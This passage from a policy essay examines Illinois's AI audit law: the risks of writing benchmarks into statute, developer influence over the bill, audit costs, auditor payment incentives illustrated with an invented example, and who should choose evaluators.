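Writing a benchmark into law could make its faults last longer. Developers would train their models to get the required result, and other researchers would use the test because it was in the law. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and amending a law can take longer. Eriksson and colleagues recommend standard methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy, instead of a standard set of benchmarks. Regulators could then replace a test that was no longer useful without new legislation, though someone would still have to decide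 when a test needed replacing.

### Who chooses the test and the auditor

In Illinois, developers will have much of this power, because each company writes the framework that its auditor checks and hires the auditor itself. The audit checks whether a company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules could still pass. However, the law requires the framework to draw on recognised standards and to use outside evaluators for catastrophic risk, which limits how weak the rules can plausibly be.

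Developers also helped write the law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and industry lobbyists urged legislators to use it to build a national standard in practice. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments clarified what qualifications auditors need, what audits cover and how company secrets are protected. Legislators also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. This could be evidence of capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

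It could equally show that legislators listened to people who knew the subject. The amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency as well as Anthropic. Legislators also kept the audit requirement, which makes the law stricter than those in California and New York, even though TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed it. The evidence so far suggests that the companies influenced the outcome but did not control it. We can't infer much from their support alone, since a company might back a law because it is useful, cheap to follow or preferable to one that might replace it.

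Audit costs could favour large companies. A $5 million audit would equal 1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Kudon warned that start-ups would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers. But companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audits, so his objection applies mainly to companies about to reach that threshold and to indirect costs. National Law Review expects the law to change vendor contracts and the checks buyers make, which could affect smaller firms too.

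The way auditors get paid is a stronger reason for concern. In an invented example, suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $4 million on average. Suppose approving a bad company carries a 10% risk of a public failure that would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business, an average loss of $2 million. The auditor would then make more money by approving the company. If the state assigned the auditor for a fixed term, a critical report would no longer put the contract at risk, and the honest report would pay better. The state could change the incentive this way without knowing the exact figures.

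The choice of evaluator matters even when all of them are honest. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines. To its credit, OpenAI published all three sets of results. But a company that could choose among evaluators after seeing their results could publish only the ones it preferred, which is why a regulator might want to choose the evaluators before testing begins.

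Developers have knowledge that outsiders lack. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and an auditor would have needed access to the unreleased model to do the same. TechNet complained that, without national standards, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right, since even a competent auditor needs to know what counts as a pass. It would be reasonable for developers to provide access and help design tests, while someone they don't pay chooses the auditor and sets the pass mark.

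From 2028, the large developers covered by the Illinois law will have to publish redacted summaries of their audits, and the state will receive the full reports. After a few years, researchers could check whether developers tend to change auditors after critical reports, and whether the new auditors are more lenient.
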